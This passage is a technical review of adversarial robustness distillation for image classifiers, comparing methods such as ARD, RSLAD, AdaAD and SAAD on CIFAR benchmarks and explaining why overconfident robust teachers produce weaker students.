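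An attack on the true label always searches for images that lower the student's probability for the true class. RSLAD's attack instead looks for ones that move the student's output away from the teacher's, in whichever direction raises the divergence. If the teacher gives three classes probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the student gives them 0.9, 0.06 and 0.04, the divergence grows when the student becomes even more confident. RSLAD's attack can therefore return an image that the student classifies correctly but with too much confidence.

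The CIFAR-10 teacher was a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES, not PGD-AT. It scored 84.92% on clean images and 53.08% under AutoAttack. From this teacher, a ResNet-18 student reached 51.49% with RSLAD and 49.19% with ARD. A MobileNetV2 student reached 50.17% and 48.34%. RSLAD students trained for 300 epochs and ARD students for 200, so Zi and colleagues also trained ARD for 300 epochs and then swapped the losses one at a time:

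| Loss in the attack | Loss in training | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 84.40% | 49.70% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 84.44% | 49.94% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 84.70% | 50.35% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 83.38% | 51.49% |

With equal training time, RSLAD led ARD by 1.8 points rather than 2.3, and its clean accuracy was one point lower. Changing the attack alone helped more than changing the training loss alone. Changing both helped more than the two separate gains combined.

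### Which soft labels help

A soft label could help simply because it is less extreme than a hard one. To test this, Zi and colleagues trained ResNet-18 students with RSLAD's losses, using labels from an ordinary teacher, the robust teacher, or label smoothing. Label smoothing needs no teacher, because it gives the true class a fixed high probability and divides the rest among the other classes.

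| Source of the soft labels | Clean, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, best checkpoint | AutoAttack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | 85.67% | 47.88% | 43.92% |
| Ordinary teacher | 85.02% | 42.87% | 42.08% |
| Robust teacher | 83.38% | 51.49% | 51.32% |

The ordinary teacher's labels gave worse results than no teacher, since PGD-AT with hard labels reached 45.83% in the same paper. Label smoothing beat PGD-AT at the best checkpoint but lost 4 points by the end of training, while the robust teacher's student lost almost nothing. Softness alone therefore does not explain the benefit. Unlike fixed smoothing, a robust teacher gives labels that vary from image to image, and this variation seems to protect the student from robust overfitting. However, the robust teacher's labels led to about 2 points lower clean accuracy than the other two sources.

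### Six teachers and robust saturation

If robust labels help, the most robust teacher should give the best student. Zi and colleagues distilled a ResNet-18 with RSLAD from six teachers of increasing size on CIFAR-10. They trained the four smaller teachers themselves with TRADES and took the two largest from another group. All figures are accuracy under AutoAttack, and the students' figures are for their best checkpoints:

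| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Student minus teacher, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.23% | 50.75% | +1.5 |
| ResNet-34 | 50.46% | 50.64% | +0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 50.47% | 50.80% | +0.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.08% | 51.49% | −1.6 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.86% | 50.49% | −6.4 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.20% | 50.27% | −6.9 |

Zi and colleagues called this pattern robust saturation. The student's robustness rises with the teacher's until the teacher is moderately large, then falls with larger teachers. They attributed the fall to the largest teachers being too complex for a ResNet-18 to imitate. The WideResNet-70-16 has about 267 million parameters, roughly 24 times as many as the student. They advised choosing a moderately large teacher, here the WideResNet-34-10, which has about four times as many parameters as the student.

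They used the term "robust underfitting" for the results at the top of the table, where the student beats its teacher. The ResNet-18 teacher is the clearest case because its student has the same architecture. A second round of training with the first network's soft labels added 1.5 points, so a ResNet-18 could learn more than it had from one round of TRADES.

The fall at the bottom of the table is small. The six students lie within 1.3 points of each other, while their teachers span 8 points. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the students were even closer together, between 55.17% and 55.94%. It is therefore more accurate to say that students stop improving than that they get worse. The two largest teachers also came from a different group and a different training procedure, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of size. Lee and Chung later found that capacity does not fully explain the effect.

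None of the six teachers was a plain PGD-AT network. Zi and colleagues did test a close variant, a teacher trained with PGD-AT plus adversarial weight perturbation, which also disturbs the network's weights during training. That teacher scored 54% under AutoAttack. Its student scored 51.62%, compared with 51.49% for the student of the TRADES teacher, and was half a percentage point more accurate on clean images. In this one test, the choice of teacher made almost no difference to RSLAD.

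### AdaAD and the teacher inside the attack

ARD, IAD and RSLAD all use the teacher's clean answer as the target for every point in the box. The teacher's own output is not constant across the box, however. In 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues, in *Boosting Accuracy and Robustness of Student Models via Adaptive Adversarial Distillation*, argued that a fixed target makes the student too smooth, which costs clean accuracy. Ideally the student would match the teacher at every point in the box, but there are far too many points to check. AdaAD looks for the point where the two networks disagree most and trains the student there:

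$$\min_{\theta_S}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta)\,\|\,q(x+\delta)\big)$$

Here $\theta_S$ is the student's weights. PGD does the search, and each step needs the gradients of both networks' outputs with respect to the pixels. If the largest disagreement in the box is small, the student behaves like the teacher throughout the box and inherits its robustness along with its clean accuracy.

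A two-class example with two pixels shows how this differs from an ordinary attack. Suppose both networks give the true class a logit lead of 5 on the clean image, and each pixel can move by 8 brightness levels. The table shows how much each network's lead changes when a pixel becomes one level brighter:

| | Student's lead | Teacher's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel one | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| Pixel two | −0.1 | +0.1 |

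An ordinary attack on the student raises both pixels by 8. This lowers both networks' leads by 3.2, to 1.8. Their outputs are the same, so training the student to match the teacher on this image would change nothing. AdaAD's attack raises pixel one and lowers pixel two. The student's lead is then 3.4 and the teacher's is 0.2, so the student gives the true class a probability of 0.97 and the teacher gives it 0.55. Training on the changed image lowers the student's confidence there. Neither network misclassifies the image, which is why Huang and colleagues say the examples need not be adversarial.

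They compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student and two teachers. They took the first teacher, a WideResNet-34-10 with 87.20% clean accuracy and 51.79% under AutoAttack, from Pang and colleagues. They do not name its training method, but it was probably PGD-AT, because both figures are close to those of the PGD-AT networks in Pang's paper. The second teacher, a WideResNet-34-20 that a different group had trained with soft labels, scored 86.03% and 57.71%. AdaIAD combines AdaAD with IAD's weighting.

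| Method | Clean, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | AutoAttack, WideResNet-34-10 teacher | Clean, WideResNet-34-20 teacher | AutoAttack, WideResNet-34-20 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 84.04% | 48.62% | 84.03% | 48.07% |
| IAD | 83.19% | 48.82% | 84.71% | 49.85% |
| RSLAD | 83.60% | 48.45% | 83.52% | 48.66% |
| AdaAD | 86.75% | 50.06% | 85.58% | 51.37% |
| AdaIAD | 87.08% | 50.74% | 85.04% | 52.96% |

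AdaAD was better than ARD and RSLAD on both measures with both teachers. Its student did 1.3 points better with the stronger teacher, while the ARD and RSLAD students changed by about half a point or less. Huang and colleagues interpreted these small changes as another case of robust saturation.

The RSLAD baseline was probably weak here. Huang and colleagues trained it for 200 epochs instead of 300 and dropped its clean-image term. It scored 0.2 points below ARD with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher and 0.6 points above it with the WideResNet-34-20. A network trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 49.21%, more than ARD or RSLAD with either teacher. AdaAD's margin over RSLAD, 1.6 to 2.7 points in this table, may therefore be somewhat too large. On CIFAR-100, AdaAD scored 26.74% against RSLAD's 27.77% with a ResNet-18 student, but beat RSLAD by 1.4 points with a MobileNetV2 student.

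### Training beyond the budget

AdaAD's examples don't have to fool the student, so it can search a larger box than the test attack uses. Huang and colleagues raised the training budget from 8/255 to 32/255 and kept the test budget at 8/255. Clean accuracy hardly changed, but AutoAttack accuracy with the WideResNet-34-10 teacher rose from 50.06% to 52.86%, a point higher than the teacher's own. With the WideResNet-34-20 teacher, it rose from 51.37% to 54.23%.

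The other methods' accuracy fell sharply under the same change, to below 60% on clean images and below 40% against AutoAttack. A budget of 32/255 lets the attack alter a small picture greatly, and a fixed label forces the student to give the same answer for every altered version. AdaAD's target changes with the image, so the student only has to match the teacher's output.

### What the teacher's gradient adds and what it costs

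Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *AdvFunMatch*, arrived at nearly the same method and measured which part of it matters. Their teacher was a WideResNet-28-10 that another group had trained on 20 million generated images, and it scored 67.31% under AutoAttack. The student was a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and every student in the comparison learned to match the teacher on the same images the student saw:

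| Attack used in training | Steps | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the true label | 10 | 85.42% | 48.99% |
| Against the teacher's clean output, as in RSLAD | 10 | 84.99% | 49.58% |
| Against the teacher's output at each step, treated as a constant | 10 | 84.36% | 49.96% |
| Against the teacher's output at each step, with its gradient | 10 | 86.67% | 52.53% |
| Against the teacher's output at each step, with its gradient | 2 | 87.93% | 51.47% |

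Updating the teacher's output at each step gained little when the attack treated that output as a constant, but including its gradient added 2.6 points. As the two-pixel example shows, an attack without the teacher's gradient does not account for the teacher's answer changing along with the student's. This may also explain why AutoAttack accuracy fell from 51.49% to 49.79% when Zi and colleagues used the teacher's output on the attacked image as the target throughout RSLAD.

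The gradient takes a lot of time and memory to compute, because every attack step needs a forward and backward pass through the large teacher as well as the small student. Lee, Cho and Kim (2023), in *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation*, timed AdaAD on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. One epoch took 10.62 minutes, compared with 2.26 minutes when the attack used only the student. Over 200 epochs, that is about 35 hours instead of 7.5. Including the teacher in the attack also raised memory use from 2,063 to 4,711 megabytes and AutoAttack accuracy from 25.62% to 28.06%.

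Lee and colleagues also found a faster way to get a similar gain. They attack only the student and add a loss term that compares how much each network's output changes between x + δ and x − δ, which indirectly matches the two networks' gradients. Adding this term to AdaAD's loss, with no teacher in the attack, gave 29.34% in 3.36 minutes per epoch.

Wu and colleagues cut the attack to two steps of 8/255 to save time. This takes two passes through the teacher and two through the student, while an ordinary ten-step attack takes ten through the student. The shorter attack is faster if a teacher pass takes less than four times as long as a student pass. With a ResNet-18 teacher and a MobileNetV2 student, making the examples took 35 seconds per epoch instead of 98. With the WideResNet-28-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student, it took 94 seconds instead of 56. As the table shows, the two-step attack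 lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by one point and raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points.

In the same paper, Wu and colleagues found that heavily altering the training images helps when a teacher supplies the labels, though it had done little for PGD-AT. AutoAugment, a fixed set of distortions chosen by automatic search, raised AutoAttack accuracy by 0.2 points for PGD-AT, 1.3 for ARD, 3.3 for RSLAD and 3.0 for AdvFunMatch. The researchers suggest that hard labels make a network too confident on heavily altered images. A ResNet-18 trained for 1,000 epochs with AutoAugment and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, reached 89.08% clean accuracy and 58.30% under AutoAttack, with no sign of robust overfitting. Much of this result comes from the very strong teacher and the long training, so it does not measure the method alone.

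### How the methods compare in later tests

Each of these papers tuned its own method and reran the others, which tends to favour the newest. Lee and Chung ran a more neutral test, training ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10 from 15 teachers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. The students' average AutoAttack accuracy was 45.2% for both ARD and IAD, 47.6% for RSLAD and 49.1% for AdaAD. With every teacher, RSLAD beat ARD and AdaAD beat RSLAD. A network trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%, higher than the averages for ARD and IAD.

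IAD's partial trust in the teacher has the weakest support of the three ideas. It gave no gain over ARD in this test or in Zi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with a ResNet-18, where IAD scored 49.10% and ARD 49.19%. Combining it with AdaAD looked useful in Huang and colleagues' tables, but when Lee and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment, the combination, AdaIAD, scored 52.30% and AdaAD alone scored 52.47%.

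Few of these comparisons used a plain PGD-AT teacher. Two that did also included all the methods, and both trained ResNet-18 students. Huang and colleagues distilled a PGD-AT ResNet-18 into a student of the same design on CIFAR-10. Lee and colleagues used a PGD-AT WideResNet-34-10 on SVHN, the set of photographed house numbers. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Training | CIFAR-10, same-size teacher | SVHN, larger teacher |
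|---|---|---|
| The PGD-AT teacher itself | 47.69% | 54.28% |
| PGD-AT, no teacher | 47.69% | 42.46% |
| TRADES, no teacher | 49.21% | 50.74% |
| ARD | 46.61% | 48.24% |
| IAD | 48.20% | 47.76% |
| RSLAD | 49.06% | 48.41% |
| AdaAD | 49.61% | 52.93% |

On SVHN, every method improved on PGD-AT by more than 5 points. The PGD-AT baseline may have been weakened by robust overfitting, since the same paper reports only 41.12% for PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, about what other groups measured at the end of training. TRADES is a stronger baseline, and only AdaAD beat it with these PGD-AT teachers. AdaAD led by 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, which is too little to justify the extra computation. On SVHN it led by 2.2 points, and its clean accuracy was also 3.4 points higher.

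## Why the most robust teachers often fail, 2025 to 2026

Researchers who want a robust teacher no longer have to train one, because they can download many of the networks on RobustBench, a leaderboard that uses AutoAttack to score them. In April 2026, the top entry on its CIFAR-100 list was a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The last of the 38 entries was a small network from Rice and colleagues' 2020 work on overfitting, with 53.83% clean and 18.95% robust accuracy.

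The top six entries all rely on a network trained on 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times as many as the CIFAR-100 training set contains. The second entry adds a filtering step to the top network after training. It scored 44.78% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to the filter lowered this to 42.25%, so even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness.

Scores on CIFAR-10 are much higher. Lee and Chung's strongest teacher there, a WideResNet-94-16, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack. It has about 366 million parameters, 33 times as many as a ResNet-18, but its students were less robust than a ResNet-18 trained without a teacher.

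### A stronger teacher and a weaker student

Lee and Chung (2025) distilled ResNet-18 students with RSLAD, which uses the teacher's soft labels in both the attack and the training loss. They measured the students at the end of training. The table shows four of their teachers, with accuracy under AutoAttack. Overfitting is the drop from the student's best PGD-20 accuracy to its last.

| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Overfitting, in points |
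|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 44.07% | 5.44 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 50.94% | 0.20 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.38% | 41.08% | 7.01 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.94% | 52.21% | 0.15 |

The weakest of these teachers produced the best student. A ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and no teacher scored 46.46%, and two of the four teachers produced students that scored lower than that.

Zi and colleagues had seen a milder version of this in 2021, which they called robust saturation and blamed on teachers too large for a ResNet-18 to imitate. The full set of 15 teachers gives little support to the idea that the teacher's size alone explains this. The students' robustness, averaged over six distillation methods, had almost no correlation with the teacher's number of parameters (about 0.06) and a weak negative correlation with the teacher's own robustness (about −0.33). Four of the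 teachers were WideResNet-28-10 networks with about 36 million parameters each, but their students' average robustness ranged from 41.8% to 48.5%.

Lee and Chung found that both harmful teachers stayed confident on training images that PGD had altered to fool the student, putting nearly all their probability on one class, usually the right one. The two helpful teachers spread their probability more widely on these images.

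### Adversarial variance

To connect the teacher's confidence with the student's overfitting, Lee and Chung split the student's expected loss under attack into three parts. Noise is the uncertainty in the labels themselves. Bias is the error of the average student. Adversarial variance is the extra loss that arises because students trained on different images give different answers. They estimated it as follows:

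1. Split the 50,000 training images at random into two halves.
2. Distil one student on each half, using the same teacher.
3. Attack both students on the same test image and record their probabilities.
4. Take the geometric mean of the two predictions, rescaled to add up to one.
5. Average the KL divergence from this mean to each student's prediction.
6. Average over the test images and repeat with a second random split.

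Suppose there are two classes, and one student gives the true class of an attacked image a probability of 0.9 while the other gives it 0.5. The rescaled geometric mean is 0.75. The divergences from it are 0.092 and 0.131, so the image contributes their average, about 0.11, to the variance. If the two students agreed exactly, the image would contribute nothing, even if both were wrong.

The variance was 0.006 for students of the WideResNet-34-10 and 0.027 for students of the WideResNet-70-16. For students of the harmful teachers, it was 0.083 (WideResNet-94-16) and 0.306 (WideResNet-28-10). Splitting the data into three, four or five parts raised all four values but did not change their order.

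Comparing four teachers can't isolate the effect of confidence, because the teachers also differ in other ways. Lee and Chung therefore took one helpful teacher, the WideResNet-70-16, and mixed the true label into its soft labels in growing proportions. The student's variance rose steadily with the share of true label, and higher variance went with more overfitting. Because only the labels changed, this is better evidence that confident labels cause the problem. It also fits Goldblum and colleagues' 2019 finding that putting even 5% of the weight on true labels ruined a student distilled on clean images.

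### Transferable samples

Lee and Chung then asked on which images the teacher is overconfident. Let $\delta_S$ be the perturbation that attacks the student and $\delta_T$ the one that attacks the teacher, and let p be the teacher's distribution. They call an image a transferable adversarial sample if

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x)\big) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\delta_S)\,\|\,p(x+\delta_T)\big)$$

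An image is transferable if the attack on the student moves the teacher's prediction closer to what an attack on the teacher would produce than to the clean prediction. Suppose a teacher gives the true class a probability of 0.95 on the clean image and 0.60 under the worst attack on it. If it gives 0.65 on the student's adversarial example, the divergence is 0.43 from the clean prediction and 0.005 from the prediction under attack on the teacher, so the image is transferable. If it gives 0.94, the divergences are 0.001 and 0.31, and the image is not transferable.

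With the WideResNet-34-10 teacher, 98.1% of training images were transferable, compared with 67.7% for the WideResNet-70-16. The shares for the harmful teachers were 19.9% and 14.9%. Across the 15 teachers, the share of transferable images correlated with the students' average robustness at about 0.94, far more strongly than the teacher's size or robustness did.

This strong correlation is of limited use for choosing a teacher, because the share of transferable images depends on attacks against the finished student. The share may also be partly a result of good distillation. Lee and Chung kept the WideResNet-28-10 teacher fixed and trained students against attacks of different strength. Stronger training attacks raised both the share and the student's robustness, so the share is not a fixed property of the teacher. In their later work, they describe the lack of transferable samples as a symptom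 of failed distillation and look for another cause.

### Entropy weights

Their 2025 remedy, sample-wise adaptive adversarial distillation (SAAD), gives more weight to images on which the teacher is unsure. The weight is the entropy of the teacher's prediction on the student's adversarial example, where c runs over the classes:

$$w = -\sum_c p_c(x+\delta_S)\,\log p_c(x+\delta_S)$$

With ten classes, the entropy lies between 0 and about 2.3. If the teacher gives one class a probability of 0.99 and splits the rest evenly, the entropy is about 0.08. If it gives three classes 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the entropy is 1.03, so that image gets about 13 times as much weight. SAAD multiplies each image's distillation loss by its weight.

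Entropy is an imperfect proxy for transferability, used because testing transferability directly would require a separate attack on the large teacher. On the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, a random transferable image had higher entropy than a random non-transferable one about 77% of the time. Lee and Chung prove a lower bound on transferability in terms of entropy, but acknowledge that it is uninformative for very confident teachers, which are the ones that cause the problem.

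Dropping the non-transferable images works less well. Lee and Chung trained a student with the WideResNet-94-16 teacher on all 50,000 images for 90 epochs, then on only the 4,839 that were transferable at that point. The student reached 44.00% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.42% when they kept all the images, and its clean accuracy was 3.6 points lower.

SAAD builds on AdaAD, which uses the teacher in generating the attack, and on the indirect gradient matching of Lee and colleagues. The table gives results for ResNet-18 students on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs. The method in the last row adds a term that matches the student to the teacher on clean images, with more weight on images where the teacher is confident.

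| Training | Clean, WideResNet-94-16 teacher | AutoAttack, WideResNet-94-16 teacher | Clean, WideResNet-28-10 teacher | AutoAttack, WideResNet-28-10 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, no teacher | 82.70% | 46.46% | 82.70% | 46.46% |
| RSLAD | 84.28% | 44.42% | 83.83% | 40.57% |
| AdaAD with gradient matching | 84.75% | 44.94% | 85.67% | 44.76% |
| SAAD | 84.27% | 50.34% | 83.69% | 50.35% |
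| SAAD with clean term | 85.54% | 50.14% | 86.39% | 49.72% |

Part of this gain comes from weight averaging, which SAAD uses and the other methods in the table do not. When Lee and Chung added weight averaging to the other methods, the best of them reached 48.18% with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, and SAAD's lead fell from 5.6 points to 2.2. The clean term also needs careful tuning, since raising its weight from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered the student's accuracy under AutoAttack from 49.72% to 42.65%.

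Changing the teacher helped more than changing the weights. Plain RSLAD with the weaker WideResNet-34-10 teacher scored 52.21%, almost 2 points more than SAAD got from either harmful teacher. SAAD scored 52.69% with a helpful teacher, a WideResNet-34-20, and the unweighted version scored 52.55% with the same teacher. SAAD is therefore most useful to someone who cannot choose the teacher, as Lee and Chung suggest.

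The entropy weights add no training time in a method that already runs the teacher on the attacked images, but the full method, SAAD, is slow. At the speeds that Lee and Chung report, 200 epochs would take about 41 hours with SAAD, 11 with ARD and 163 with AdaAD. SAAD is faster than AdaAD because it approximates the change in the teacher's output linearly, which requires one backward pass through the teacher instead of one at every attack step.

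On CIFAR-100, with the leaderboard's top network as the teacher, a ResNet-18 trained with SAAD reached 27.58% AutoAttack accuracy, compared with 24.81% for the best earlier method. On Tiny-ImageNet the gain was smaller, from 22.52% to 23.42%.

### The robustly unlearnable set

The 2025 paper did not explain why confidence on some images does so much damage. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace it to training images that the student cannot learn to classify robustly in a way that carries over to new images. To find these images, they trained 60 networks of the same design, using ten random seeds for each of six procedures: PGD-AT, TRADES, and ARD with each of four teachers.

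They took each of the 60 networks at the epoch where its robust test accuracy peaked and attacked all 50,000 training images with PGD-10. An image is robustly unlearnable if all 60 networks misclassify it under attack, and learnable if all 60 classify it correctly under attack. Many images are in neither set.

| Design | Unlearnable images | Learnable images |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 19,385 |
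| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 21,899 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 19,610 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 16,397 |

The unlearnable set is 18% of the training data for a MobileNetV2 and 3% for a WideResNet-34-10. Larger networks learn most of the images that the MobileNetV2 cannot, so those images are not simply mislabelled or unreadable.

The name "unlearnable" is slightly misleading, because a ResNet-18 trained past its peak does eventually classify these images correctly under attack, though apparently by memorising them. Lee and Chung tested this by shuffling the labels of the unlearnable images and running PGD-AT. The network still fitted nearly all of them, and its robust test accuracy followed the same curve as with the correct labels. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images seriously reduced that accuracy.

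The shuffled-label test matters because the definition of unlearnable images is partly circular. Images that a network has not fitted when its test accuracy peaks are bound to be the ones it fits later, as that accuracy falls. The test gives independent evidence that a ResNet-18 learns almost nothing useful from the unlearnable images.

The set also depends on the attacker's budget. The next table shows its size for a ResNet-18 and the robust accuracy of students trained with two teachers, the helpful WideResNet-34-10 and the harmful WideResNet-28-10. On the unlearnable images, the helpful teacher's average entropy was 1.906 and the harmful teacher's was 0.198.

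| Budget | Unlearnable images | Student of the unsure teacher | Student of the confident teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38 | 80.18% | 79.46% |
| 4/255 | 642 | 72.03% | 65.47% |
| 6/255 | 2,518 | 63.37% | 52.34% |
| 8/255 | 5,217 | 55.47% | 41.85% |
| 10/255 | 7,865 | 48.11% | 35.31% |

The choice of teacher hardly matters when there are almost no unlearnable images, but the gap between the students grows to more than 13 points at the usual budget of 8/255.

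### The mechanism in one gradient

Consider an image with two possible classes, and let the student's single output f be the logit for the correct one. The student's probability for that class is $q = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. If p is the teacher's probability, the gradient of the distillation loss with respect to f is the same difference as for any soft label:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial f} = q - p$$

On an unlearnable image the student finds no usable pattern, so its logit stays near 0 and its predicted probability q stays near 0.5. An unsure teacher with p = 0.5 gives a gradient of about 0, so the image has almost no effect on the weights. A confident teacher with p close to 1 gives a gradient close to −0.5, about the same as a hard label, so training pushes the logit up even though there is no usable pattern to learn.

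| Student's probability | Gradient, teacher at 0.5 | Gradient, teacher at 0.8 | Gradient, teacher at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| 0.9 | +0.4 | +0.1 | −0.1 |

The unsure teacher also corrects the student if it starts to memorise the image. If the student's probability rises to 0.6, the gradient becomes positive and training pushes the logit back down, whereas training with the confident teacher keeps pushing it up.

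### The two-layer model

Lee and Chung prove that this pressure leads to memorisation in a simplified model. Each image consists of several patches, each a list of d numbers. One patch carries the signal. In a learnable image, the signal is the pattern u, with strength α and a sign that gives the class, +1 or −1. In an unlearnable image, it is a different pattern, v. The remaining patches are random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_n$, independent of the class.

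The student has one layer of m filters $w_r$ and adds up the cubes of their responses to the patches:

$$f(X) = \sum_{r=1}^{m}\sum_{j} (w_r \cdot x_j)^3$$

Every filter in the student must stay perpendicular to v, so the student cannot detect the signal in the unlearnable images. This constraint represents the limited capacity of a small network. During training, the attack can only weaken the signal patch.

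The model has two teachers, both robust and both confident on learnable images. The "good" teacher ignores v, so it gives each class a probability of 0.5 on unlearnable images. The "bad" teacher uses v and is nearly certain on those images. The names refer only to how well each teacher suits this student, and the bad teacher is the better classifier by itself.

Lee and Chung prove two results, which hold with high probability under their conditions. Both measure robust test error on new images of the learnable kind:

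- **Adversarial training with hard labels.** Without unlearnable images, the student learns u and its robust test error goes to zero. With a few unlearnable images, it still learns u but also memorises the noise in at least one of them, and its robust test error is about one half or more, no better than guessing.
- **Adversarial distillation with unlearnable images present.** With the good teacher, the noise responses stay as small as they were at the start and robust test error goes to zero. With the bad teacher, the student does as badly as with hard labels.

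The proof compares how fast a filter learns the signal and the noise. Because the network cubes each response, a response grows at a rate proportional to its square. A quantity $z$ that starts at $z_0$ and grows by $c z^2$ per step stays small for about $1/(c z_0)$ steps and then shoots up.

For the signal, c is proportional to α³. For one noise patch it is proportional to $\sigma_n^2 d / N$, where N is the number of training images. All the learnable images push the filters towards u, but each noise patch appears in only one image. With initial weights of size $\sigma_0$ and a learning rate η, the two times are roughly

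$$T_{signal} \sim \frac{1}{\eta\,\alpha^3\sigma_0}, \qquad T_{noise} \sim \frac{N}{\eta\,\sigma_0\,\sigma_n^3 d^{3/2}}$$

In the settings of their simulation (α = 5, $\sigma_n$ = 0.4, d = 100, N = 200), learning the noise takes roughly 390 times as long as learning u by this estimate, so the student learns u first. It then classifies the learnable images confidently, their gradients shrink towards zero, and their noise patches stop affecting training. On unlearnable images the student's probability is still 0.5. Under a hard label or a confident teacher, the gradient stays near −0.5 long enough for the noise term to grow. Under an unsure teacher, nothing drives the noise term in one direction. The guarantee for the good teacher covers only a limited number of steps, but extends well beyond $T_{noise}$.

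An attacker can then exploit the memorised noise. In the proof, the attacker scales up the memorised noise patch within the budget, flips its sign against the true class and adds it to the noise patches of a new image. The student responds more strongly to this pattern than to u.

Lee and Chung found a similar pattern in CIFAR-10 test images. Between the best and last checkpoints of a PGD-AT ResNet-18, 10.21% of the images went from correctly to incorrectly classified under attack, and only 3.30% went the other way. Without an attack, the last checkpoint still correctly classified more than 95% of the images in the first group, but its accuracy on them fell to near zero as the perturbation budget rose to 8/255.

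### Experiments on CIFAR-10

To test the theory on photographs, Lee and Chung built subsets of CIFAR-10, replacing 0% to 20% of the learnable images with unlearnable ones. They trained ResNet-18 networks with PGD-AT and with distillation from the WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-34-10 teachers. Robust overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images under PGD-AT and under the confident teacher. With the unsure teacher, test robustness stayed stable even at 20%, and robust accuracy on the training images levelled off below 100%, which suggests that the student did not fit the unlearnable images.

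They also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. The confident one, a WideResNet-70-16 with 66.10% under AutoAttack, had an average entropy of 0.059 on the unlearnable images. The unsure one, a WideResNet-34-20 with 57.71%, had an entropy of 1.882, about as uncertain as an even choice among six or seven classes. The figures are the students' AutoAttack accuracy at the end of training:

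| Method | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.07% | 49.62% |
| IAD | 40.49% | 48.66% |
| RSLAD | 38.40% | 49.86% |
| AdaAD | 40.51% | 52.08% |
| AdaAD with gradient matching | 43.91% | 52.73% |
| Average | 40.68% | 50.59% |

In these tests, the choice of teacher mattered more than several years of work on the loss function. The worst method with the unsure teacher beat the best method with the confident teacher by almost 5 points.

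However, measuring at the last epoch makes the difference look larger. Students of the confident teacher lost an average of 7.23 points of robust accuracy after their peak, while the others lost 0.53. If these losses were measured with PGD-20, early stopping would have narrowed the gap under that attack from 12.5 points to about 5.8. Overfitting late in training therefore seems to explain about half of the gap. The theory explains the other half less well, because in its model the student goes wrong only after it has learned the signal.

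### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

Finding the unlearnable set with 60 networks would take far more computation than the distillation itself. Lee and Chung found that the sets from different training methods overlap strongly, so they use a single network as a stand-in. Their selection rule works as follows:

1. Train one network of the student's design with PGD-AT and keep the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy.
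2. Attack the training images with PGD-10 on that network, and keep the ones it misclassifies.
3. Run each candidate teacher on these attacked images and compute the average entropy of its predictions.
4. Choose the teacher with the highest average.

Across 19 CIFAR-10 teachers from the leaderboard, this average had a correlation above 0.9 with the student's final robust accuracy, and a reference network trained with TRADES worked as well as one trained with PGD-AT. The rule takes one adversarial training run in total, whereas distilling a trial student from every candidate teacher would take one per teacher.

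High entropy alone can't make a good teacher, because a network that gave every class a probability of 0.1 on every image would have maximum entropy and teach the student nothing. The rule avoids this problem in Lee and Chung's tests because every candidate teacher was already more robust than the student's architecture could become with PGD-AT or TRADES alone. Someone choosing among weaker teachers would also need to check their accuracy.

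### What this predicts for a PGD-AT teacher

None of this work focuses on the plain PGD-AT network as a large teacher, but the mechanism gives a fairly clear prediction of when to stop training one. At its best checkpoint, a PGD-AT network has not yet fitted the hardest attacked images, so its predictions on them should be spread out. By the end of training, it has fitted almost all of them to hard labels and should be confident. A student of the final checkpoint would get nearly hard labels on the images where such labels do the most harm, and distillation would be little more than PGD-AT.

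Lee and Chung trained a ResNet-18 with PGD-AT for 200 epochs and saved the last checkpoint and the best one, which usually came between epochs 100 and 120. They then used each as the ARD teacher of a new ResNet-18. The student taught by the best checkpoint overfitted less than a network trained with ordinary PGD-AT, and the student taught by the last checkpoint overfitted more. Both teachers came from the same run, so they differed only in how long they had trained.

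The prediction is less secure when the teacher is much larger than the student. At their best checkpoints, all ten PGD-AT ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 8,360 training images, while all ten WideResNet-34-10 networks failed on only 2,608. A wide teacher may therefore already be confident, even at its best checkpoint, about thousands of images that a ResNet-18 cannot learn. Stopping early should still help, but probably less than in the experiment with two networks of equal size. Measuring the teacher's entropy on the student's hard images at several checkpoints would test this with little compute.

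### Capacity, data and the limits of the evidence

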